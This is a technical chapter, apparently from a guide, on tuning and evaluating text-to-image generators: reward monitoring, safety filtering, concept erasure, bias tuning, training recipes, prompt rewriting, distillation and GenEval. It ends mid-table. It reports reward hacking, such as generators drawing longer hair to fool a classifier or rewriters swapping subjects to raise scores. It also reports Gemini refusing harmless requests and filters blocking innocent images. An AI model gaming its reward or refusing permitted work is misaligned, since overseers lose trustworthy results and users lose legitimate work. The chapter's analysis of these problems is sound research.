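A workable routine starts before training. Choose about 50 prompts that the training set doesn't contain, including a flat logo, a pencil drawing, a dim scene, a crowd, a page of text and a few rare subjects. Generate eight images for each with fixed starting noise and keep them as the baseline. Then repeat this every ten updates or so and record:

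- the training reward on these prompts;
- at least one scorer of each kind that training doesn't use, for preference, adherence and defects;
- the average distance or Vendi score within each prompt, and the spread of brightness and saturation across prompts;
- the share of images that got worse on every held-out score, since an average can hide a collapse on a few prompts.

Someone should also compare the images with the baseline's without knowing which is which. A VLM can do some of this. Ba's team showed a VLM early, mild examples of each scorer's typical failure, and its verdicts then agreed with those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images. Each check cost $0.015. When the VLM detects a collapse, the system drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint, because the team found that a run is hard to recover once the damage is obvious.

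For a run with 1,152 rollouts per update at 10 sampling steps each, 400 test images at 40 steps every ten updates add about 14% to the time spent generating images. The patterns to look for are these:

| Training reward | Other measurements | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Held-out scores rising, diversity steady | Continue |
| Rising | Held-out scores steady, diversity falling | Compare grids of images, then add or strengthen a diversity reward |
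| Rising | Defects increasing, other scores steady | Return to an earlier checkpoint and add a defect detector |
| Rising | Preference or adherence falling at two checks in a row | Stop and return to the checkpoint before the fall |
| Flat | Anything falling | Stop, since further training has only costs |
| Falling | Anything | Look for instability in the algorithm rather than hacking |

Requiring two checks in a row guards against random variation, which is considerable with 50 prompts. But if people see a clear fault, that is reason enough to stop, whatever the scores are. Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out scores mildly optimises those scores, so the final comparison needs prompts and judges that played no part in the choice.

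## Preventing harmful and biased images

The scores that developers usually track during tuning don't measure harm. A generator can follow prompts, satisfy raters and produce varied images, and still draw sexual images of real people. Developers can act against such images in the training data, in the generator's weights, or in the product built around the generator. Which of these matters most depends on how they release the model. Classifiers on a company's servers can't block images made with a downloaded copy of the weights, so protection in an open model depends on its training data and weights.

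### Filtering the training images

A model trained without graphic violence has little basis for generating it. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* gives this as OpenAI's reason for removing violent and sexual images before training its 2022 generator. Without the filter, the model would have produced graphic images on request and might have produced some for innocent prompts. Developers of newer models also filter their training data. The *HiDream-O1-Image* team uses a pretrained classifier to remove inappropriate images and drops samples whose captions match a list of sensitive terms.

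As a side effect of the DALL-E 2 filter, models trained on the filtered images sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the full set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, the filter had removed more images of women, possibly because its classifiers were biased. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

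OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. The ideal weight for an image is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{all}}(x)}{p_{\text{kept}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{all}}$ is how common such images were before filtering and $p_{\text{kept}}$ how common they are afterwards. If 86% of the images of women survive and 94% of those of men, each remaining image of a woman should count about 9% more than one of a man. After reweighting, both words were within about 1% of their original frequencies.

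Reweighting restores the balance of the original collection, which may not be fair. It also can't recover kinds of images that the filter removed completely. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the broad filters less selective and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

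Filtering the training data does little to prevent deceptive images. A fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs, for example, combines two subjects that are harmless separately, and a useful generator has to be able to depict both.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure starts from a finished model and trains it to stop drawing something. Gandikota and colleagues published a widely used version in 2023, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs the name of the concept but no images of it, because a frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. Written for a flow model, with $c$ as a prompt that names the concept, the loss is

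$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \Big\|\, v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \Big(v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2 .$$

This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when the prompt names the concept, and the model learns to shift its prediction by $\eta$ times that change in the opposite direction. Guidance then multiplies this shift by the guidance scale. With $\eta = 1$, a guidance scale of 3 and an unchanged unprompted prediction, each generation step moves away from the concept by three times the original change.

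The researchers used the method on Stable Diffusion to remove nudity, artists' styles and classes of object. For a style, they trained only the layers that process the prompt, so the style disappears when a user names it. For nudity, they trained the other layers, since the model can produce nude images that users haven't asked for. With broad concepts, they found a trade-off between erasing the concept completely and leaving other subjects intact. Developers should therefore test the model on ordinary prompts, to check for general damage, and on subjects close to the erased concept. For nudity, these include swimwear, classical sculpture and medical drawings.

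Researchers have since recovered supposedly erased concepts from models treated with several erasure methods. The erasure loss constrains the model's predictions only on the prompts and noisy images used in training, so the weights can still contain the concept. Erasure can make an unwanted image much rarer in normal use, but developers shouldn't rely on it to stop someone determined to generate that image.

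### Training on safe and unsafe pairs

Preference training can also aim to prevent harmful images. *SafetyDPO* (2024) applies a version of the Diffusion-DPO loss to synthetic image pairs for harmful prompts, with the safe image as preferred and the harmful image as rejected.

Erasure steers the model away from unsafe content, while training on pairs of unsafe and safe images also teaches it what to draw instead. For a prompt about a bloody street fight, the safe image might show two people arguing in the same street.

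One team trained a separate LoRA for each kind of harm, then merged them into one. They reported removing seven times as many harmful concepts as earlier methods. That figure measures how many concepts the method covers, not how often the model still produces unsafe images.

As with ordinary DPO, the loss can fall while the model gets worse at generating both the preferred and the rejected image, so developers need to test the model separately on harmless prompts. The method also requires someone to make and store unsafe images. Doing this with sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so developers have to prevent those images by other means.

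### Checks around the generator

Commercial services add checks before and after generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks for a model the company launched in September 2026. A language model first determines whether the request breaks OpenAI's policies and, if so, refuses it. A second model, trained to reason about images and intentions, then examines the text and any uploaded pictures. It also examines the finished image before the user sees it.

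OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden images. These are some of the results for Sunburst, one of the model's two versions, with the previous model's rate in the last column:

| Policy | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
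| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |

The other version, Flare, showed an unsafe image for 1.41% of all prompts. None of the differences from Images 2.0 in how often unsafe images were shown is statistically significant, and some of the prompt sets are small. The extremism percentages, for example, suggest a set of only 39 prompts. Even with no failures on 39 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%.

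Preventing sexual images depends almost entirely on blocking, since only a tenth of the sexual prompts led to a safe image. Most prompts about hate and politics produced a harmless image. Either the generator avoided the forbidden content or the prompts weren't strong enough to produce it, and the figures don't show which.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026. Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports that the model's two versions showed unsafe images for 1.72% and 2.14% of 3,077 difficult prompts. These rates are higher than those published for 2.5, but OpenAI also compared the two models directly and found no significant overall difference. The new model also makes short animations, which can break a rule even when no single frame does. OpenAI acknowledges that it still finds these cases hard to detect.

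Safety checks now cover the knowledge a model can write out in an image as well as what the image depicts. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with questions on biology and hacking, and had it draw its reasoning and answer as text in an image. Neither version reached the company's threshold for high risk, but OpenAI blocks dangerous biological content in images as a precaution.

### Wrongful refusals

A service could bring its rate of unsafe images to zero by refusing every request, so that rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. OpenAI (2025) tracked both when it tested image generation in GPT-4o, under the names "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse". The system card for Images 2.5 gives no rate of wrongful refusals. Google DeepMind gives neither rate in *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, or in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), which covers Nano Banana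 2.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who make fashion advertising complain that swimwear pictures were blocked, and one reports that a picture of a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle was blocked too. These complaints show that wrongful refusals happen, but not how often.

Even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones will stop about one harmful request and five harmless ones in every 1,000, so 84% of its refusals are mistakes. The total number of mistakes can also be large. OpenAI's users were making more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and 0.5% of that is 15 million.

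### Refusal in unified models

During alignment tuning, language models learn to refuse some requests, which they can do because a refusal is text. A network that outputs only pixels can't refuse this way, so other components usually handle refusals for image generators. Unified models, which process text and images in one network, could learn to refuse requests themselves.

HiDream-O1-Image processes the prompt and the pixels in a single transformer, but that transformer outputs only pieces of an image. A written refusal would have to come from another component, such as the language model that rewrites the prompt.

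OpenAI built image generation into its language model in 2025 (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). But the refusals it describes for Images 2.5 come from checks before and after the image model.

It is less clear how much Google's generators themselves contribute to safety. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image can answer with text as well as images, and Google lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among its safety measures, along with filters on the data and the product. The model may well have learned to refuse some requests itself. *Gemini Omni Flash* (Google DeepMind, May 2026) lists production filters and a watermark as the post-training measures for its video model. A developer could measure the generator's contribution by running the same harmful and harmless prompts with the outer filters on and then off. Until somebody publishes such a test, it is safest to assume that a unified model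 still needs the filters.

### Marking images as generated

Some deceptive images will pass every check, and an innocent picture can deceive people when shown with a false caption. Provenance marks help viewers recognise such images as generated. OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata, a signed record of origin attached to the file, and SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark in the pixels. Google also uses both for Nano Banana 2, according to Digital Watch's *Nano Banana 2 brings Flash speed to Gemini image generation*. The metadata is lost if a website strips it. A mark is good evidence that an image is generated, but a missing mark proves little, because many generators don't add one.

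### Measuring who appears in the images

Stereotyping shows up across a set of images. A hundred pictures of lawyers with no women among them suggest a bias, even though any single picture of a male lawyer is unobjectionable. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's own description of DALL-E 2's risks used lawyers and flight attendants as examples of gender and racial bias.

To measure this, a developer generates many images for prompts that leave the person open, such as "a photo of a CEO". People or a classifier then sort the images by apparent gender, age or skin tone. If $\hat p_k$ is the share of images in group $k$ and $q_k$ the target share, the distance from the target is

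$$D = \tfrac12 \sum_k |\hat p_k - q_k| .$$

With 100 images per prompt and a true share of one half, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Classifier errors also make an unbalanced model look more balanced. If 10% of the images show women and the classifier gets 5% of each group wrong, the measured share will be 14%. The classifier also relies only on how a figure looks, which is a crude proxy for gender or ethnicity.

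### Tuning the balance

To correct an imbalance, a developer can adapt the distribution-level reward that Baran and colleagues used to keep images varied, with $D$ as the distance. Each image's reward is the amount by which $D$ would rise if that image were removed. For example, if eight of ten CEO images show men, two show women, and the target is half of each, $D$ is 0.30. Removing an image of a woman would raise $D$ to 0.39, and removing an image of a man would lower it to 0.28, so the reward is 0.09 for each image of a woman and −0.02 for each image of a man. The rewards shrink as the shares approach the target.

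Shen and colleagues pursued the same aim in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), using a loss that compares a set of images with a chosen distribution. They substantially reduced gender and racial bias for prompts about occupations. They also trained a model with a target of 75% young and 25% old people, to show that the target needn't be an equal split.

This kind of tuning is open to reward hacking. If the classifier relies on long hair to recognise women, the generator may learn to draw longer hair. The target also has to depend on the prompt. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it had drawn racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. It said the model had also become far more cautious than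 intended and refused some harmless requests.

### Whether any target is neutral

The main objection to such tuning is that no choice of $q_k$ is neutral, so a company that tunes representation imposes its politics on its users. Equal shares misrepresent professions that are mostly male or mostly female. Employment statistics differ between countries and preserve the effects of past discrimination. World population shares would look odd in a picture of a Norwegian village.

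One reply is that an untuned model also has a target, which is the proportions in its training images. Guidance and preference tuning then exaggerate those proportions because both favour the most typical picture. Leaving the model alone is therefore also a choice, though a less deliberate one.

People who disagree about what share of a profession's images should show men can still agree on some errors. If 70% of the people in a profession are men and the model draws men 98% of the time, it is wrong whether the goal is equal representation or matching the real share. A model that draws a man when the prompt asks for a woman is also wrong under either goal. Developers can correct both faults without agreeing on the ideal share.

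The objection holds between those two standards, and better measurement won't remove it. A developer who tunes a model to do more than correct the agreed errors should publish the target and the prompts it applies to, and always let an explicit request override the target.

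## Full recipes and the last steps before release

Every training stage changes the model that the next stage starts from. The results of a stage copied from a published recipe therefore also depend on the stages before it, so it helps to compare whole recipes before borrowing parts.

### Six recipes compared

The table covers six generators whose developers have published the order of their training stages. Some details on Seedream 2.0 come from ByteDance Seed's *Doubao Text-to-Image Technical Report Released!* (2025), a summary of the company's longer report. The last row is from *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), in which NVIDIA describes an autoregressive generator it built from a language model.

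| Model | Stages in order | Published amounts | Judgments of generated images | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 2.0 | Pretraining, continued training, SFT, training on rewards, prompt rewriter, network that enlarges the images | Millions of images in continued training | Reward models for adherence, aesthetics and lettering | Size of the SFT set |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Pretraining at 256 and 512 pixels, then at 512 to 2048, SFT, GRPO, few-step distillation | 700,000, 250,000 and 10,000 steps up to the end of SFT | Three reward models for generation, two for editing | Number of different images |
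| ERNIE-Image | Pretraining at 256, 512 and 1024 pixels, SFT, DPO, few-step distillation | 8 billion parameters | Human choices between images | Images and steps per stage |
| Krea 2 | Pretraining at 256, 512 and 1024 pixels, midtraining, SFT, preference pairs, GRPO, optional few-step distillation | Billions of images at low resolution | Automatic and human pairs, then rewards for aesthetics, adherence, lettering and defects | Steps per stage |
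| NextStep-1.1 | Pretraining at 256 and 512 pixels, annealing on selected images, GRPO | 500,000, 20,000, 20,000 and 1,000 steps | PickScore and text recognition | Size of the selected set |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image | Training at up to 256, 512 and 1024 pixels, GRPO | 35,000, 90,000 and 70,000 steps, then 200 rounds of GRPO | One VLM judge, with 70% of the weight on adherence and 30% on quality | Results for image editing |

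Other recipes differ mainly in what follows SFT. Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) went from pretraining to DPO. Qwen-Image (2025) used SFT, then large-scale DPO and smaller-scale GRPO. HunyuanImage 3.0 follows SFT with DPO and several reward-based methods, and Seedream 3.0 largely keeps the order of Seedream 2.0. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses 450 million recaptioned images, raises the resolution in four steps from 256 to 1024 pixels, and finishes with SFT.

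### What the recipes share and where they differ

The teams that give a schedule all start at low resolution. Five of the six models in the table also train on selected images, and all six then train on judgments of their own or similar images. This order makes sense because a network drifts towards whatever it trained on most recently, so training on the broad collection last would undo much of the effect of the selected images. The later stages also rely on scarcer material, such as human comparisons, and take less compute. For Z-Image, everything after pretraining took 24,000 of 314,000 GPU-hours, about 8%.

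Stages with the same name can differ greatly in scale. Qwen-Image-2.0's SFT stage has 10,000 steps with 4,000 to 16,000 images each, for a total of 40 to 160 million images, counting repeats. Emu's used fewer than a million. Qwen's SFT may therefore include some of the training that Krea's team does in midtraining.

The biggest disagreement is about preference training. Krea's team uses preference pairs to prepare the model for GRPO, while Baidu's team stops after DPO. In the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, Baidu's researchers say that a strong base model and a strong reward model need only a few DPO steps, which leaves little opportunity for reward hacking. They also add the ordinary flow-matching errors on both images to the loss:

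$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.35\,e_\theta(x_w) + 0.15\,e_\theta(x_l).$$

The last term rewards the model for predicting the rejected image well, to stop it from widening the gap between the two images simply by getting much worse at the rejected one.

StepFun and NVIDIA both use GRPO without a separate SFT stage. NVIDIA started GRPO once repeated sampling consistently produced some good images that followed the prompt, which is a more useful condition for when to start than a fixed number of steps. Both generators are autoregressive, so their success doesn't show that a flow model could skip SFT as easily.

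Teams also combine specialists at different points. Krea's team merges the weights of its specialists after SFT. Qwen's team trains separate generation and editing specialists with reinforcement learning and distils them into one student. Baidu's team uses specialists in lettering, digital art and other domains as teachers during few-step distillation. Combining specialists later lets each one train for longer, but the team has to maintain several full models until then.

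### What one stage contributes

Few measurements isolate the effect of a single stage. People preferred Emu after SFT to its base model in 82.9% of comparisons, and SDXL after DPO to the original version in about 70%. Qwen-Image-2.0's gain from reinforcement learning corresponds to a preference rate of about 61%. These figures don't establish that returns shrink from one stage to the next, because they come from different models, years, prompts and voters, and a strong model has less room to improve than a weak one.

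Each comparison also measures a stage only in the position where the team put it. To find out whether SFT still matters when reinforcement learning follows, a team needs four versions of one model, with a quality score $Q$ for each:

$$I = Q_{\text{SFT+RL}} - Q_{\text{SFT}} - Q_{\text{RL}} + Q_{\text{neither}} .$$

If $I$ is zero, the two gains add up. If it is negative, the stages partly duplicate each other, and the team could consider dropping one. Each comparison above has only two versions, which is too few to determine $I$.

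There is much more detailed evidence on what reinforcement learning adds. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its public Flow-GRPO version on GenEval's 553 prompts. They made 32 images per prompt with each model, from the same starting noise. If $m$ of $n$ images are correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one correct image is

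$$1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 4 correct images out of 32, for example, a selection of 8 includes a correct one 70% of the time. The last column below gives the number of images from the original model that it takes to match the success rate of one image from the tuned model:

| Skill | Original, 1 image | Original, best of 32 | Tuned, 1 image | Original images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
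| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Colours on the right objects | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 8 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | more than 128 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 31 |

The average of 31 is not representative of any single skill. For most skills, reinforcement learning increased how often the model produced images that the original model could already produce. Picking the best of 8 images from the original model recovered 90% of the gain on the first five skills, but only 41% on position.

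For 31 of the 100 position prompts, the original model produced no correct image in 32 tries. The tuned model got these prompts right 93% of the time. The original model's problem was mostly layout. When it drew both requested objects, it arranged them correctly in only 5% of cases, compared with 98% for the tuned model. Zhang and Liu think the network learned something from its successes on other position prompts that carried over to these, because all prompts share the same weights.

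This qualifies the test for telling a pretraining fault from a tuning fault. Reinforcement learning may still fix a prompt that fails in all of 64 tries if similar prompts sometimes succeed. Some failing prompts have no similar prompts that succeed. For "a purple bear", the original model drew a purple toy every time, which the detector counted as a teddy bear, and the tuned model still did so. These GenEval figures come from one generator tuned on one reward, with an object detector as the judge, so the number of images needed could be quite different with another generator, reward or judge.

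### Rewriting users' prompts

A user may type "a dog in the forest", while a typical training caption also describes the breed, the light, the trees and the camera angle. Developers therefore often put a rewriter, a language model that fills in the missing description, in front of the generator. If it expands a request $s$ into caption $c$ with probability $q(c|s)$, the user's images come from

$$p(x|s) = \sum_c q(c|s)\,p_\theta(x|c).$$

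The generator now receives the kind of caption it was trained on. But the rewriter fills in everything the user left open, and if it always writes the same caption for a given prompt, the images can vary only as much as that caption allows.

Training data for a rewriter is easy to make by working backwards from detailed captions. For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues have a language model turn long captions into short, conversational requests that omit many details, then fine-tune the rewriter to recover the caption from the request. Qwen's team does much the same with a 9-billion-parameter model. It first sorts captions into general images, portraits, text and complex text, then removes details such as lighting or layout and records each removal. Reversing these records gives the rewriter examples of how to reason from a short request to a full description.

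Matching a caption doesn't guarantee a better picture, so both teams continue with reinforcement learning. The rewriter produces several expansions, the generator renders them, and reward models score the images. Krea's team adds rewards for staying faithful to the original request, since a rewriter could otherwise score highly by replacing a dull subject with a pretty one. The team also checks for unacceptable content and for additions the user clearly didn't ask for. These faults are rare, so an ordinary penalty would seldom affect training. The team instead uses the checks as gates on the whole reward, so an attractive image can't make up for a violation.

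The prompts for this stage come from real requests, images that staff voted down, bug reports and many variations on known failures. Krea's team keeps prompts that are hard but still produce some good results, for the same reason as in reinforcement learning on the generator.

Prompt rewriting helps some requests and harms others. With Baidu's 3-billion-parameter rewriter, ERNIE-Image's accuracy on long passages of text rose from 0.964 to 0.973, but its GenEval score fell from 0.89 to 0.87. The score for putting colours on the right objects fell from 0.79 to 0.72. GenEval's prompts are short but already contain everything the test checks, so a rewriter can add little and may make them harder for the generator to follow. On OneIG, a broader benchmark, the rewriter raised the overall score of the fast version, ERNIE-Image-Turbo, from 0.534 to 0.566. Reasoning and variety improved, but prompt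 adherence fell from 0.880 to 0.868.

NVIDIA's system gained 11.1 points on short prompts and 4.8 on long ones when language models planned the image first. The larger gain on short prompts would make sense if they leave more to fill in. However, the system could also look up information and choose the best of up to four images, so planning may account for only part of the gains.

One way to preserve the user's request is to edit the prompt rather than rewrite it. Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, first extract the objects in a prompt, their attributes and the relations between them. Their editor then deletes, reorders and inserts words. They trained it with SFT on 144,000 pairs of prompts, then with reinforcement learning on 24,000 prompts, using four edits per prompt and three images per edit. Averaging the rewards for the three images limits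 how much one lucky image can raise an edit's score.

They tested several versions with Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Version | Gain in aesthetic score | Requested relations found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed style words added to each prompt | 0.53 | 59.6% |
| Full editor | 0.63 | 69.6% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 58.6% |
| Free rewriting instead of edits | 0.57 | 58.4% |
| Without the reward for objects and relations | 0.68 | 61.1% |

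Without reinforcement learning, the editor preserved relations no better than a fixed list of style words. Free rewriting did no better even with the same rewards, which is a good reason to limit what a rewriter may change. The measurement favours the full editor, though, because the networks that detect relations also supplied its training reward. Human judgments show a smaller effect. Judges found the editor more faithful than Promptist, an older learned rewriter, in 36% of comparisons and less faithful in 27%, with the rest tied.

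The editor also worked on the newer generator FLUX.1-dev without retraining. It raised the share of relations found to 62.4%, compared with 46.0% for fixed style words. A team can therefore probably keep its rewriter when it replaces the generator, but should test it again.

### Few-step distillation

A flow model that uses 40 steps and guidance needs 80 passes through the network for each image. Few-step distillation trains a copy of the model, called the student, to make comparable images in far fewer passes. Baidu's student takes eight passes and Qwen's takes four.

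Four large steps of the original model give a blurred average of many possible pictures, and the student has to learn to settle on one of them. Most of the recipes here use distribution matching distillation (DMD) or a relative of it. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The student turns random noise into an image in a few steps.
2. The algorithm adds fresh noise to that image.
3. The frozen original model, called the teacher, estimates how to change the noisy image to make it more typical of the teacher's images.
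4. A helper network, which keeps training on the student's latest images, estimates how to make it more typical of the student's.
5. The student's weights change so that its image moves in the teacher's direction and away from the helper's.

In the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, the gradient for the last step is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s_{\text{fake}}(x_t) - s_{\text{real}}(x_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big].$$

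Here $x_\theta$ is the student's image and $x_t$ is its noisy version. The score $s_{\text{real}}$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $x_t$ under the teacher, and $s_{\text{fake}}$ is the same for the student. For a flow model, we can compute both from the predicted velocity $v$ as $s = -\big(x_t + (1-t)v\big)/t$.

A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose each image is a single number, the teacher's images centre on 0 and the student's on 1, and both have a variance of 1. Without added noise, the scores are $-x$ for the teacher and $1-x$ for the student. Their difference is 1 everywhere, so every update lowers the student's outputs until the two centres meet and the difference disappears. The student only has to match the teacher's overall distribution, not reproduce the teacher's image for a particular starting noise.

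This objective penalises missing variety only lightly. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that heavily penalises images the teacher would almost never make. But if a student makes only half of the teacher's images, in the right proportions, the divergence is just $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Krea's team chose a variant called trajectory distribution matching (TDM), which compares student and teacher at several noise levels along the path instead of only at the finished image. TDM needs no training images and has few settings to tune, and the resulting student can run with different numbers of steps. The same training run also builds guidance into the student.

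Krea 2's distillation comes after reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that a student can only imitate its teacher, so distilling last passes on the gains from every earlier stage. If the team distilled first, it would have to distill a new student after any later improvement to the full model. However, distilling first would let reinforcement learning use the fast student, which needs much less compute to generate rollouts. DMDR, a 2025 method that Baidu's team builds on, combines the two stages by using rewards during distillation.

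The Qwen team writes that the fast version's teacher was the model before reinforcement learning, but the team compares the fast version's images with those of the model after reinforcement learning. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain from reinforcement learning the fast version keeps.

People notice the loss from distillation more than automatic tests do. ERNIE-Image-Turbo scores 0.87 on GenEval without the rewriter, only 0.02 below the full model, and the two are equal on long text. But in Baidu's blind evaluation, where people passed or failed each image on seven criteria, the pass rates fell on all of them:

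| Criterion | ERNIE-Image | ERNIE-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial structure | 89.9% | 83.3% |
| World understanding | 94.1% | 90.2% |
| Physical consistency | 92.6% | 83.6% |
| Aesthetic design | 83.0% | 75.6% |
| Style match | 84.8% | 74.7% |
| Creativity | 62.8% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy of knowledge | 95.2% | 94.6% |

Images can also become less varied. On OneIG's diversity measure, Z-Image scores 0.194 and Z-Image-Turbo 0.139, although the two may differ in more than the number of steps. Baidu's team used specialist teachers to try to limit such losses, because they found that a single teacher didn't guide the student equally well in every domain.

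### A plan for a small team

A small team that wants to adapt an open base model of about 2.5 billion parameters, and can rent eight GPUs for a week, should begin by measuring the model. They could collect 200 prompts from likely users, sort them by skill, and make 32 images for each. Generating the images would take about three GPU-hours at 1.75 seconds per image, the speed Bhatnagar measured for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Judging all 6,400 by hand would take about 18 hours at ten seconds each, but a VLM can do most of the judging if people check a sample of its answers.

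The results for each skill suggest what to do:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Most single images are correct | Leave this skill alone |
| A longer, more literal prompt fixes the failure | Use a rewriter |
| Single images often fail, but the best of 8 usually succeeds | Select from several images, or use reinforcement learning if users will request very many |
| Some prompts never succeed, but similar ones do | Use reinforcement learning with many prompts of that kind |
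| No prompt of that kind ever succeeds | Choose another base model, or train on captioned examples |

**Prompt rewriting** comes first because it takes few resources and changes the prompts that every later stage has to handle. An ordinary language model can do it if instructed to keep every object, number, colour and position. Before adopting it, the team should compare images from about 100 original and rewritten prompts and count the details the rewriter lost or invented. Prompts that are already precise should not be rewritten.

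**SFT** is worthwhile if the model's faults, such as harsh colours or poor texture, affect whole pictures. The team should first check whether the released model has already been through SFT. The team can start with a few hundred excellent images, since the first 100 gave Emu most of its gain, and check them for duplicates, wrong captions and a single dominant style.

**Preference pairs** come next. Making two images for each of 20,000 prompts takes about 19 GPU-hours, and Lu and colleagues' training run on a model of similar size took 21 GPU-hours. The team should save the starting noise and label the pairs with a public scorer. Before training, people should judge about 200 of the pairs. If the scorer's labels often differ from theirs on the faults the team wants to fix, the model will learn the wrong preferences. Baidu's two extra loss terms are a sensible safeguard, although the best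 weights may differ for another model.

**Reinforcement learning** should follow only if repeating the first measurement still shows a skill worth improving and a reward can measure that skill reliably. Published runs with a re-noising method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took about 20 to 180 GPU-hours per reward. A short trial can miss later gains. In Zhang and Liu's own training runs, the first 26,000 images improved results little more than one extra try would have. The model made 44,000 to 78,000 images for prompts about relations before it began to succeed on position prompts that had always failed.

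**Distillation** comes last and is needed only if speed matters. *Spectral Amplitude Purification in Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation* (2026) distils Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into a student that generates images in two or four steps, training LoRA weights for both the student and the helper network. Training runs for 4,000 iterations, then for another 2,000 with an adversarial loss, in which a further network learns to tell the student's images from real or reference ones. Krea's team avoided adversarial methods because they are hard to tune, so a small team could inspect the student after the first 4,000 iterations and stop there if it is good enough.

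The team should finish all other changes to the model before distilling it, because any later change would mean distilling again. It should then repeat its tests of quality, variety and harmful prompts on the student, with the rewriter switched on. A four-pass student can make eight images in 32 passes, fewer than half of the 80 that the original needs for one. Picking the best of eight may therefore recover some of the lost quality, though less if the eight look alike.

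Excluding SFT and distillation, the plan takes roughly 60 to 220 GPU-hours if every run works the first time, or about $130 to $450 at Z-Image's assumed rate of $2 per hour. Failed runs could multiply that, but the time people spend choosing and judging images will probably still cost more. A team that can run only one training stage should probably train on preference pairs made with its own model, because they target that model's actual faults and the training is fairly simple.

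## Evaluating an aligned model

Alignment tuning has worked if the model makes better images than it did before. Developers have three kinds of evidence for this, and each can mislead in a different way.

| Evidence | How it is produced | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Software looks for each thing the prompt asked for | Whether the content is right | Appeal, and anything outside the checks |
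| Learned judges | A preference scorer or a VLM rates each image | Adherence and appeal over thousands of images | Faults the judge can't recognise |
| Human comparison | People choose between two images without knowing which model made which | Which model these people prefer on these prompts | The reason for the preference |

### GenEval, step by step

The best-known automatic check dates from 2023. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, filled templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]" with 80 kinds of everyday object. The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and two objects with different colours. The software scores each image in five steps:

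1. A detector outlines every object it recognises with a confidence of at least 0.3. For counting, the limit is 0.9, because the detector otherwise reports too many copies.
2. The software checks that the requested objects are present and, for counting, that the number is exactly right.
3. For position, it compares the centres of the objects' boxes. "Left of" requires a minimum horizontal distance, which grows with the size of the boxes.
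4. For colour, it cuts out the object, makes the background grey, and has CLIP choose among phrases such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue car".
5. The image passes only if every check passes. The model's score is its pass rate on each task, averaged over the six tasks.

On 1,200 images, these verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88%of the time. The best generator that Ghosh and colleagues tested scored 61%.

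### How GenEval drifted from human judgment

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people judge images that eight generators from 2022 to 2025 made from the old prompts, with three annotators per image. These are six of the eight:

| | GenEval score | Correct according to people |
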